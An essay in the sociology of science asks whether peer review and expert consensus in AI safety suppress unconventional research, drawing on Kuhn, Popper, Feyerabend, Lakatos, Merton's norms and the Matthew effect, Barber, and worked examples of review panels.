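# Does expert consensus suppress unconventional approaches in a young research field? The sociology of science and the case of AI safety

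## The claim and the five premises it needs

Some critics of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, say the field turns away the unconventional ideas it most needs. They argue that because the community is small, judges its own members' work and depends on a few funders, researchers crowd into topics it already approves of. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that research "coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely".

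AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Other parts include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, and policy. The field's boundaries are disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no agreement in practice on what makes a topic AI safety. They argue for counting all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy that people in the field often treat as marginal. On any definition the field is young. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early home for alignment research, around 2000, but Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety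 and Ethics Research* (2025), a 2016 paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning researchers five technical problems to start on. The field has grown fast since then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the workforce at about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The critics' picture of a small circle therefore fits the field of 2015 better than the field of 2025, although the number of people who judge the field's work may not have grown as much as its membership.

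### How experts became the judges

Peer review, in which experts in a researcher's own field vet articles and grant proposals, is younger than the scientific journal. *Peer Review* (2020), a short history by the historian of science Melinda Baldwin, traces the common belief that the two are equally old to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who misread the habits of a seventeenth-century editor. Refereeing in something like its present form began in the 1830s, when William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society of London write a signed, public report on each paper the society received. He and John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it, and struggled to draft a report both would sign. The society kept the written reports but made them confidential advice. Later in the century, scientists began to see the referee as a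 gatekeeper for the whole literature, and many journals relied on a small number of prominent men to do the work.

Refereeing nonetheless stayed optional until the Second World War. Editors of commercial journals relied on their own judgment, and *Nature* had no systematic external refereeing until 1973, as Baldwin explained in *The Rise of Peer Review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018). When the American journal *Physical Review* sent one of Albert Einstein's papers to a referee in 1936, he angrily withdrew it. Funders were equally informal. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, generally let its own employees choose whom to support, whether or not they understood the science.

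Public money changed this. US federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and legislators began to ask what the country was getting for it. In 1975 Congress held hearings on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, after three legislators attacked its grants as frivolous. One of them, John Conlan, charged that staff ignored the referees and funded whatever they liked. Scientists answered that only other scientists could judge a proposal, and Congress dropped the plans for closer control. The name "peer review" spread in the same years, and Baldwin points out that the name limits who is entitled to an opinion. By the 1990s few journals or funders anywhere operated without peer review.

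On this account, peer review owes its prestige much more to a dispute over who should control public money than to evidence that referees choose better than editors or staff do. As late as 2011, a report for the British House of Commons found little solid evidence that peer review works. Expert review may still be a good method, but its prestige is weak evidence of that.

The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford turned this history into an argument in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015). He argues that scientists lost freedom and incentive to challenge orthodoxy in three steps: when science became a paid profession in the nineteenth century, when states began to fund it through peer-reviewed proposals, and when projects grew very large. His reasoning about the first step applies most directly to a small field. Wealthy amateurs answered to nobody, and aristocratic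 patrons had different whims, so they did not push everybody the same way. Professionals depend on their colleagues' opinion for their living, so they all face pressure from the same source. Stanford was replying to philosophers who think that today's larger and better-connected communities examine more alternatives than their predecessors did. He grants that professional standards probably improved the work in many ways.

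### The argument

Applied to AI safety, the critics' claim comes to this:

1. Experts in the field share standards about which problems and methods are worth pursuing.
2. Judging by those standards, they rate unconventional proposals below their merit.
3. Their ratings decide who gets money, posts and attention.
4. People whom they turn down have no adequate second route.
5. The field therefore explores less than would serve its aims.

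Here, an unconventional approach is a research proposal that departs from the problems, methods or assumptions most experts in the field accept. Consensus-based evaluation means using those experts' pooled judgment to decide what to fund, what to publish or whom to hire.

Few people would object to premise 1 on its own. Every working science has shared standards (the historian Thomas Kuhn called them, together with the achievements behind them, a paradigm), and a field without any could not tell good work from bad. Critics and defenders disagree about premise 2, because a low rating is a fault only if the proposal deserved a higher one. Premises 3 and 4 connect experts' opinions to what happens to a project. One panel's mistake delays the applicant by a few months if twenty funders decide independently, but it may end the project if there are only two or three funders and they talk to one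 another.

The other four premises don't fully support the "therefore" in premise 5. They establish that some worthwhile work goes undone, but not how much or what it would cost to support it. As an invented example, suppose a panel reviews 100 unconventional proposals, 4 of which would pay off. It funds 5, including 1 of the good ones, and rejects 95. Of those rejections, 92 are right, or about 97%, but the panel also loses three of the four good ideas. Defenders of expert review can cite the first figure and critics the second, though both describe the same decisions. Whether the panel should have funded more proposals depends on how much one good idea is worth compared with the cost of funding the dozens of failures needed to find it.

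Those figures do not show bias against unconventional proposals, either. Reviewers misjudge every sort of proposal, and a panel that also misses three in four good conventional ideas is inaccurate in general rather than biased against unconventional ones.

### Suppression, correct rejection and neglect

Suppose a statistician who has spent years counting fish proposes a way to estimate how many flaws testers have failed to find in an AI model. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The statistician would treat flaws the same way. Two teams search the same model separately. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. If *a* is 40, *b* is 30 and *m* is 12, the estimate is 100. The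 teams have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 are still hidden.

The proposal goes to a panel, and a reviewer notices that the formula wrongly assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will find the easy ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. A developer would then be told that few flaws remain when many do. The statistician has no answer to this objection and the panel declines the proposal, which is a correct rejection.

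Suppose the statistician now has an answer: a correction for uneven difficulty, and a pilot study in which the corrected estimate came close to what later teams found. The panel still marks the proposal down because it uses neither interpretability nor a benchmark the reviewers know, and funds an equally good proposal that does. This is suppression, because the experts have rated an approach below its merit for departing from what they accept.

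In another case, the statistician keeps studying fish because nobody tells ecologists that AI companies have this problem, and the people who test models never took a course in ecology. This is neglect, because there is no proposal for anyone to turn down.

Someone who searches the literature five years later finds nothing in any of the three cases. The funder's files would help a little, since they show whether a proposal ever arrived and therefore whether the gap is due to neglect. It would be harder to use them to tell suppression from correct rejection. Both leave a low score and a paragraph of sensible-sounding reasons, and nobody knows whether the method works because nobody did the research. Yet the three cases need different remedies. More lenient review would fund the statistician with the good correction, but it would also fund the one without it and do nothing for the one who never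 applied.

Some cases are borderline, such as a researcher who never writes an unusual proposal because they know what reviewers like. Stanford describes scientists as choosing the projects most likely to be funded, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people there avoid work they expect the company to block from publication. Under the definitions above, this is neglect because nobody rejected anything, but the evaluators still caused it, and a count of rejected proposals would miss it.

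The same ambiguity appears in real figures. Agent foundations is a research direction that studies mathematically what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. In the conference papers that Silva classified, its share of safety work fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, mainly because the rest of the field grew while agent foundations went from roughly six papers a year to eight. Reviewers may have disliked it, it may have had little to offer, or newcomers may have trained in other things and never considered it. Accepted papers cannot show which explanation is right, especially since much of the field's work appears on web forums and never goes to a conference. Individual opinions do not settle the question either. In the interviews behind *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso judged several theoretical programmes unlikely to end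 up helping with safety, but that low rating may be correct.

### Two kinds of consensus, and two kinds of unusual

Experts can agree on what is true and on what to work on, and AI safety has a document for each kind of agreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had over 100 contributing experts, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how well safety measures work. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as an "agenda-focused complement" to that report series and hope it will inform research funding.

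Only the second kind of agreement bears on premise 1. Two researchers may both accept that some models behave differently when they detect a test, while one wants better tests and the other wants to study the model's insides. Even researchers who agree on the most promising direction may disagree about how many people should pursue it. The Singapore document began with proposals from existing reports. A draft then went to more than 100 participants and through several rounds of revision until it held points of broad agreement. Such a procedure tends to drop a direction that only two in a hundred people believe in, which is appropriate if the aim is to report what most experts think. It would do harm if a funder treated the list as complete. However, the list is long, running from risk assessment to society's resilience after an accident, so a proposal with an unusual method could still fit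 under one of its headings.

"Unconventional" is also ambiguous, because it mixes novelty with research risk. Novelty is how far work departs from the existing literature, and researchers usually measure it by unusual combinations of topics or references. Research risk is how uncertain it is that a project will succeed. Estimating the number of flaws the way biologists estimate fish populations is novel but carries little research risk, since two teams and a formula will certainly produce a number, and checking that number against a third team's findings is routine. A tenth attempt to prove a theorem that everybody wants proved is very risky but not novel. A funder with a single grant to give may have good reason to avoid risk, but the critics object to reviewers who mark a proposal down for being unfamiliar. A study that combines novelty and risk can't show which of them the reviewers disliked.

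### What evidence each premise needs

The natural way to test premise 1 is to ask researchers to rate research directions and measure the spread of their answers. An average is not enough, since a field split into two hostile camps can have the same average as a field in full agreement. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on human subjects. Respondents across disciplines thought such research valuable, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less. If that pattern is general, researchers may share standards within parts of the field more than across the whole. The sample is small, though, and came mostly through one conference that deliberately mixes disciplines. AI safety relies little on journals, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists other ways its standards spread, including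 career advice, web forums, forecasts and prize competitions, alongside research papers.

Testing Premise 2 calls for experiments, because only an experimenter can hold merit fixed. The experiments should measure the novelty penalty, which is how much an expert's score drops as novelty increases and quality stays the same. Stanford cites a medical example in which reviewers rated fictitious studies supporting conventional treatments above studies with equally strong evidence for unorthodox ones. Grant decisions can substitute for an experiment only where someone later found out how good the rejected work was.

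Premise 3 is best tested in funders' files, by checking how closely awards follow scores and how often staff overrule the reviewers. Conlan asked the NSF about this long ago. If staff overrule reviewers freely, the critics have to direct their argument at the staff.

Testing premise 4 requires following rejected applicants to see whether they found other funding, did the work unpaid or left the field. AI safety researchers can reach readers unusually easily, since anyone can post a preprint or write on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective and admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, as Transformer reports. It is harder to get a salary or computing power by posting work online.

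Testing premise 5 requires comparing AI safety with how the field would look under different rules for choosing projects, which nobody can observe. Mathematical models can show when a community would gain from continuing to pursue more approaches, and other sciences offer rough parallels. The most direct test would be for a funder to allocate part of its budget by some other rule, such as a lottery among competent proposals, and check years later which part had funded the more useful work.

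## Kuhn: why shared standards both produce and resist new ideas

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher who popularized the word "paradigm", described ordinary research as "tending at first to suppress" novelties but also, in the same sentence, as very effective at bringing them about. Much of the book explains how both can be true. Writers who blame expert consensus for holding science back often cite Kuhn, and the first part of his description gives them some support.

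### How a paradigm breaks down

Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes a paradigm as starting with an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Later students learn the field from the same solved problems, so they seldom disagree about fundamentals. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely (one sympathetic reader counted at least 22 senses), but in a 1969 postscript he reduced the senses to two. The narrow sense is a solved problem that students learn to imitate, and the wide sense is everything a scientific community shares, including its laws, models and values. Premise 1, that experts share standards, concerns the wide sense.

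Kuhn called research within a paradigm normal science, and eighteenth-century chemistry is one of his main examples. Chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. This fit the fact that wood loses weight when it burns, and phlogiston also explained why metals are so alike. Chemists used the theory to choose experiments and interpret the results. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle in normal science, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

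Metals gain weight when roasted, which was a problem for the phlogiston theory. Such a mismatch between theory and observation is an anomaly. A few Islamic chemists had known about the weight gain, and some seventeenth-century investigators concluded that the metal takes something up from the air. Most chemists saw no need for this explanation, since roasting also changes a metal's colour and texture, and its weight might change too. Later chemists used balances more, learned to trap the gases a reaction gives off and, under Newton's influence, came to treat weight as a measure of matter. They found more and more cases of weight gain but kept phlogiston, suggesting that it had negative weight or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left.

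Meanwhile chemists were discovering that air is not the only gas, and they struggled to fit the new gases into the phlogiston theory. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. He saw this as a usual symptom of crisis, in which people still work within a paradigm but no longer agree on what it is. Antoine Lavoisier then proposed that burning bodies combine with oxygen from the air. Most of his contemporaries concluded within a decade that his theory fitted the facts better, although Joseph Priestley, who had prepared oxygen himself, never accepted it. Kuhn called this kind of change, where one paradigm replaces another, a revolution. Chemists lost the old theory's explanation of why metals are alike, but for much of the following century they did not count that against Lavoisier's theory.

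Most anomalies never lead to a revolution. Kuhn's chapter *The Response to Crisis* recounts that for sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone listened. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and the mathematicians had applied the theory wrongly. A referee who rejected those proposals because the change seemed unnecessary would have been right. But much the same reasoning would have held back a good idea in the seventeenth century, when some people proposed that burning bodies absorb something from the air. Kuhn thought chemists passed over these early combustion theories because they did not address a recognised problem.

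Kuhn chose his own cases, and they do not prove a general law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* says it is controversial whether any episode was a revolution in his strict sense. By 1969 Kuhn had dropped the claim that a crisis always precedes a revolution and said only that one usually does.

### The essential tension

Kuhn gave the shortest version of his argument in *The Essential Tension*, a paper for a 1959 University of Utah conference on how to identify creative scientists. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science education. Kuhn argued that almost all research, including that of the greatest scientists, is convergent. It rests on a settled consensus that students absorb from textbooks, which teach them what problems matter and how to solve them. He was replying to the popular view that a creative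 scientist drops all preconceptions and thinks "divergently", striking out in new directions. The tension of the title is that a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast.

Kuhn argued that work within a tradition eventually breaks the tradition, because scientists notice a small discrepancy only when they expected an exact result. Exact expectations come from long work within one theory, often with instruments that nobody would build without trusting it. Newton's followers could see that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from what his theory predicted, whereas an astronomer with no theory of gravity could have measured the orbit for years without finding anything odd. Kuhn thought that resistance to giving up a theory helps as well. Scientists who gave one up at the first discrepancy would never learn which discrepancies are serious, while those who hold on keep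 working at the problem until they either solve it or can no longer explain it away.

Kuhn illustrated this with an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards for fractions of a second. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people named these as normal cards without hesitation. At longer exposures, they began to sense that something was wrong. Even at forty times the exposure needed for normal cards, more than a tenth of the odd cards still went unidentified. The experiment supports one half of Kuhn's case, that expectation delays recognition. It doesn't test the other half, that expectation makes recognition possible, which would require a group of people who had never seen a pack of cards. Such people, though, would probably not find a red six of spades strange.

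So Kuhn was defending consensus. He compared changing paradigms to retooling a factory, which he called "an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". In *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, the philosopher Vasso Kindi reads him as saying that dogmatic commitment to established norms drives science's success.

Kuhn's defence has limits that critics of AI safety could make more of than they do. New theories usually start out crude, with most of the evidence favouring the old theory. Kuhn wrote that the sciences would have very few major revolutions if hard-headed people judged every new paradigm from the start by how many problems it solved. Somebody has to back a new paradigm early, on faith. In 1969 he suggested that this happens because scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, so a few gamble on the new idea while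 most carry on as before. He thought this might be how a scientific community spreads its risks. He also observed that most proposed theories prove to be wrong, and that science would cease if everyone embraced each one.

Kuhn was defending a community whose members differ in judgment, and a grant panel can undo this arrangement by averaging its reviewers' scores. If two of ten reviewers give a proposal 9 out of 10 and the other eight give it 3, the average is 4.2, and a panel with a bar of 6 rejects it. If each reviewer had a tenth of the budget to spend alone, the two who gave it 9 would have funded it.

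Kuhn also thought that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, because they are less committed to the old rules. He admitted that this was close to a cliché and that nobody had studied it properly. If he was right, AI safety's fast growth should help it produce new paradigms, but newcomers who need a grant or a job have reasons to adopt the established view quickly.

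### Scoring a proposal from outside its paradigm

Kuhn argued that no neutral standard can decide between competing paradigms. He called this incommensurability, and he meant several things by it. Rival groups disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it gave no mechanical cause for gravity, and his followers eventually decided that it didn't need to. Rivals also use the same words differently. Before Copernicus, part of what people meant by "earth" was something that stays in place, so a moving earth sounded like nonsense. Most controversially, Kuhn wrote that the two sides work "in different worlds", in a sense he admitted he could not explain further. As a result, he said, "each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defense".

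Philosophers accused Kuhn of making science irrational. He replied in 1969 that scientists do have good reasons for preferring one theory to another, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that two competent people can weigh these differently without either making a mistake. He wrote that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice" that would bring them to the same decision.

Suppose a funder asks a reviewer who runs experiments on existing models to score a mathematical proposal from agent foundations on rigour and importance. She marks it down on rigour because it contains no measurements, and on importance because it won't make any model safer by next year. The applicant would mark her work down too, for measuring "goals" that nobody has defined. Both are applying their own standards competently. The funder then compares the 3 she gave this proposal with the 7 she gave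 a project like her own, but part of the gap reflects how far each applicant's standards are from hers.

If no standard exists outside the paradigms, nobody can judge the proposal's merit at the time, so critics cannot support the charge of suppression any more than defenders can show that the rejection was correct. Critics therefore need the milder position Kuhn took in 1969, that scientists share values which a reviewer can apply well or badly.

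Most unconventional proposals aren't that far from the field's shared standards. For example, the reviewer who found a fault in the fish statistician's formula could explain it in terms the statistician would accept, and the statistician could answer.

When words are the obstacle, Kuhn recommended translation. Each side finds the terms that cause trouble, explains them in everyday language and learns to predict what the other would say. He thought most people find this threatening, and a reviewer with twenty proposals to read has little time for it. A concrete result that outsiders can understand but not explain works faster. Kuhn expected some of them, especially people just entering the profession, to decide that they had better learn how the other group did it. To persuade reviewers this way, an applicant needs a striking result before the grant arrives, which is feasible for an idea that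 takes a month of work but much less so for one that needs a large computing budget.

### Popper, Feyerabend and Lakatos

Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories, agreed that normal science exists but thought it dangerous. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a book of essays on Kuhn's work, he wrote that a scientist who learns to apply the ruling theory without questioning it has been badly taught. Kuhn said that he and Popper disagreed most openly about the value of deep commitment to a tradition and about the term "falsification".

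Kuhn objected to falsification on the grounds that every theory conflicts with some observations all the time, so if any misfit were enough to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject them all. If only a severe misfit counted, Popper's followers would have to say how severe, and Kuhn doubted that they could. He thought scientists give up a theory only when they have another to replace it. Popper conceded that some stubbornness is useful, because people who yield to criticism too early never find out what their theory can do, so the two men differed partly in degree. Kuhn's reply is convincing about when to abandon a theory, but it gives funders no reason to refuse money to the few people who want to attack one.

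Paul Feyerabend, Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, wanted scientists to keep inventing rival theories even while the accepted one works. He argued that some of a theory's failures can be seen only with the help of a rival. His favourite example was Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, which contradicts the second law of thermodynamics in its original, exceptionless form. Physicists could show this only once they had the rival theory that heat is the motion of molecules. Kuhn found the proposal impractical because developing even one successful theory is so hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also found it destructive to the way modern science is organised. The practical objection is strong when a new approach needs its own particle accelerator, but weak when it needs only one mathematician's salary for a year.

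Feyerabend also complained that he couldn't tell whether Kuhn was describing science or recommending a way to do it. Kuhn said he was doing both, because a theory of why science succeeds has consequences for how scientists should behave, and the fact that successful scientists behave that way is evidence for the theory. This evidence is weak because he had no comparison group. The mature sciences he studied had both a consensus and solvable problems, and the consensus may have resulted from their success rather than caused it.

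Imre Lakatos tried to keep Popper's demand for criticism while accepting much of Kuhn's history. He divided science into research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members protect and a belt of secondary hypotheses that they adjust. A programme is progressive while the adjustments predict new facts, and degenerating when they only explain failures away. Lakatos thought that several programmes should compete and that a new one deserves time to develop. Kuhn answered that a hard core looked much like a paradigm, and that Lakatos needed criteria for recognising a degenerating programme at the time, not just in retrospect. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, but he wrote in 1971 that journals should refuse its papers and foundations should refuse to fund it.

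### Can a field without a paradigm suppress ideas?

AI alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that nobody has yet produced an achievement for the rest to build on. If they are right, Kuhn seems a poor authority for the critics, because he thought that fields at this stage have competing schools and no consensus.

Kuhn's best example is research on electricity in the early eighteenth century. According to *The Route to Normal Science*, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a side effect, others gave the two equal standing, and a third group started from conduction and treated electricity as a fluid. No school could reject an idea on behalf of the whole field. The profession began to ignore holdouts only after Benjamin Franklin's theory had won most people over.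 Franklin reported that Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the leading electrical researcher on the Continent, lived to be the last of his school except for one pupil. So critics can't easily claim both that AI safety has no paradigm and that its paradigm shuts people out.

Kuhn softened the contradiction in 1969. He now held that every school has its own paradigm, and that a mature field differs because its paradigm identifies solvable puzzles. He also said that paradigms belong to groups of people rather than to subjects, and that a typical group has perhaps a hundred members. AI safety is large enough to contain several such groups. Interpretability researchers might have firm standards, and reject proposals that don't meet them, even if the field as a whole has none. But a rejected applicant could then try another school, so one school's standards aren't enough to shut an idea out of the whole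 field.

One possibility is that the field has imported its consensus from a parent discipline. Kuhn allowed for this. He treated biochemistry as an exception to the usual pattern of competing schools because it grew out of mature sciences, and he noted that even a field at the fact-gathering stage may take its guiding beliefs from another science. Borrowed beliefs can lead researchers to leave out evidence. Early students of electricity had learned from the physics of their day to explain things by particles in contact. They took the bounce of chaff off a rubbed glass rod for a mechanical effect, so almost none of their descriptions mention it, though it was evidence of electrical repulsion.

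Machine learning could play the same role in AI safety, by teaching reviewers to expect experiments and benchmarks. That would explain a low score for the fish statistician. It wouldn't explain agreement about which problems matter, since the electricians shared the same underlying physics and still disagreed about most things. AI safety also grew out of other fields, including philosophy and mathematics. If reviewers import standards from their own disciplines, reviewers from different disciplines should score the same proposals differently.

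Alternatively, the researchers may disagree while the funders agree. A survey would then find a divided field, even though most of the money went to one approach. Funders could shut out an idea this way without any paradigm, but Kuhn's account offers little support for that claim. He described scientists as working for an audience of colleagues who alone judge the results, which leaves out a foundation's staff. Stanford's argument that people who depend on the same source of money all face the same pressure fits this case much better. Premise 1 would have to refer to funders instead of experts. Kuhn's defence of consensus would no longer apply either, because agreement among funders doesn't train anyone to notice when a result is wrong.

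The field may also have converged too early, agreeing on problems and methods before any achievement justified it. In Kuhn's histories the achievement usually comes first. Yet he also said that a new paradigm's success is "at the start largely a promise", so the difference between early and premature agreement is one of degree. The electricians who thought electricity was a fluid committed to that idea well before they had the evidence for it, and their theory could barely explain attraction and repulsion. But the idea led several of them to try bottling the fluid, which resulted in the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. Franklin's explanation of the jar then did the most to win over other researchers. The fluid theorists' early commitment was productive, but they were only one school among several, and the others would still have been at work if it had failed.

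Kuhn's theory would support the critics if a field agreed prematurely. Kuhn described a mature paradigm as supplying puzzles that a clever researcher can count on solving, so repeated failure by good researchers is a sign that something is wrong with the theory. Suppose instead that a field agrees to work on raising a benchmark score, and nobody knows whether a higher score means a safer system. Its members would be as reluctant to change course as any scientists doing normal science, but they could not learn from their results that they should.

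AI safety researchers have a particular reason to converge early, because they think their problem is urgent. Kuhn attributed much of the speed of mature science to scientists' freedom to choose problems they can solve over problems that are pressing, a freedom he said engineers and many doctors lack. He also observed that specialist journals and societies usually appear when a science gets its first paradigm, but that medicine, technology and law have them because they serve an outside need. The rapid growth in AI safety conference papers could therefore reflect demand for the work, and is poor evidence that the field has a paradigm.

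## Merton, Barber and Polanyi: scepticism, status and justified orthodoxy

Kuhn explained scientists' resistance by what their training had taught them to expect. The American sociologist Robert Merton looked instead at the rules scientists hold one another to and the rewards they compete for. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four such rules, which he inferred from scientists' habits, their writings on the scientific spirit and what made them indignant. He was writing when Nazi physicists were contrasting "Aryan" science with a supposedly inferior kind, and he wanted to know what sort of society science needs.

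### Why criticism should protect new ideas

Under the norm Merton called communism, findings belong to everybody, so scientists should publish them and can keep only the credit. Disinterestedness requires scientists to answer to their colleagues for their claims, whatever they stand to gain. The other two norms, universalism and organised scepticism, matter more here because they govern how experts treat claims they dislike.

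Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whoever makes it. It also means that anyone competent may have a scientific career. Merton cited Charles II, who reproved the Royal Society for wanting to keep out the statistician John Graunt, a tradesman, and told it to admit any more such tradesmen it found. However, one of Merton's criteria is agreement with "previously confirmed knowledge". A claim that contradicts what scientists in the field believe therefore starts at a disadvantage, even when the judges are fair to its author.

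Under the norm of organised scepticism, scientists should suspend judgment until the evidence is in and then examine the claim by logic and observation. The scepticism is organised because the community makes it a duty, through refereeing and open argument, rather than leaving it to people who are sceptical by temperament. The duty covers old beliefs as well as new ones, which is why Merton expected churches and governments to resent it. Criticism can therefore protect a newcomer, because a critic who follows the norms has to give a reason that the newcomer could answer, and the accepted view has to withstand the same questions.

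Merton knew that scientists break these norms. In the First World War, German, French and English scientists accused one another's nations of dishonesty and incompetence. He argued that such episodes reaffirm universalism, since national bias is disgraceful only to people who accept the norm. But this shows only that scientists believe in universalism. A referee who writes in confidence can still ignore it without anyone finding out.

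Two modern studies suggest how far practice falls short. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the work is scientifically valid. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the authors in the co-authorship network. Even co-authors of an author's co-authors gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, though neither group had much to gain from favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that reviewers favour work from their own school of thought. They did not measure the manuscripts' quality, so the closer reviewers may have been too generous or the more distant ones too harsh.

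Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied more than 3,000 letters in prominent journals that criticised particular papers. The letters mostly criticised successful work. In one journal, *PNAS*, the average criticised paper had more citations than about 68% of comparable papers. Criticised papers also tended to be more novel, but in most of the journals this was because novel papers attract more citations. A critical letter had no detectable effect on how often other scientists later cited the paper, and few of them cited the letter. So scientists do criticise established work, in line with Merton's norm, but they seem to take little notice of the criticism. A referee's criticism of an unpublished manuscript has much more effect, because it can keep the manuscript out of the journal.

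### The Matthew effect

Merton later described a process that could keep good work from getting attention even if no reviewer disliked it. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, and on scientists' letters, diaries and biographies. The laureates repeatedly observed that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in St Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have.

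According to Merton, famous scientists received disproportionate credit mainly in two situations. When a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together, readers remembered the famous name. One laureate said he put his name last to give his co-authors some credit, but people credited him with the whole paper anyway. When two scientists made the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually got the recognition. A physicist said he had been on both sides. As a young man he had watched famous people get credit for things he had also worked out, and he now suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton thought the laureates were credible witnesses because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. But they were recalling memorable cases, so the interviews can't establish how often an equally good paper by an unknown author goes unnoticed.

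The effect matters beyond scientists' careers because, as Merton pointed out, recognition also brings better facilities, which make further good work easier, which brings more recognition. He called this cumulative advantage. It works on institutions too, since the centres with the best record get the most money and then attract the most promising students. Six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. Those figures do not separate advantage from ability, since the six may have taught better or may have admitted students who would have succeeded anywhere.

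Attention accumulates in the same way. Merton cited one finding that a chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, and another that psychologists chose 15 to 23% of what they read because of who wrote it. Suppose fifty researchers each have time to read ten of the hundred papers published in a month, and each picks the names they know. They will all read much the same ten papers, and their authors will be better known next month. The other ninety will go largely unread, without anyone having rejected them.

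Merton saw a benefit in this, because a well-known name gets a good idea noticed quickly in a literature too large for anyone to read in full. He thought it became harmful when reputation replaced judgment. For example, the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merits in it after learning that he had written it. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave like this.

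The Matthew effect puts unknown authors at an equal disadvantage whether their papers are conventional or unconventional. It becomes a bias against unconventional approaches if unknown people propose more of them, as Kuhn believed, although an eminent scientist with a strange idea benefits from it. It also bears on premise 4 in a field with few funders, because an applicant without a reputation who fails with one funder has the same disadvantage at the next, even if the second funder never learns of the first refusal.

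Talented people can miss out on recognition or funding even when nobody is biased against them. The French Academy had forty seats, and Descartes and Molière never held one. Merton attributed such omissions partly to bad judgment but mostly to the fixed number of places. Similarly, a funder with money for ten projects and fifteen good applications will reject five good ones however well it judges.

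### Barber's catalogue of resistance

Bernard Barber, another American sociologist, complained in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scholars had studied resistance to science from churches and ideologies but had paid much less attention to resistance from scientists themselves. He collected historical cases and sorted them by the source of the resistance.

Scientists sometimes reject a discovery because it contradicts a theory they hold, offends their religion or doesn't fit their idea of a proper method. Lord Kelvin, for instance, had trouble accepting James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light because he wanted a mechanical model of it. Resistance also has social sources. Scientists may discount a discovery because its author has low standing, and Merton cites Barber for cases in which journals refused such work and scientists later recognised its importance. Specialists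 may ignore an outsider, as many doctors at first ignored the chemist Louis Pasteur. Rival schools resist each other's findings, scientific societies can lend their authority to the resistance, and older scientists may resist younger ones.

The catalogue is useful because each source suggests a different remedy. Hiding authors' names might help those with low standing, but it does nothing about a referee who wants a mechanical model. Recruiting reviewers from other disciplines might get around that demand, but it could make matters worse if they treat the author as an outsider.

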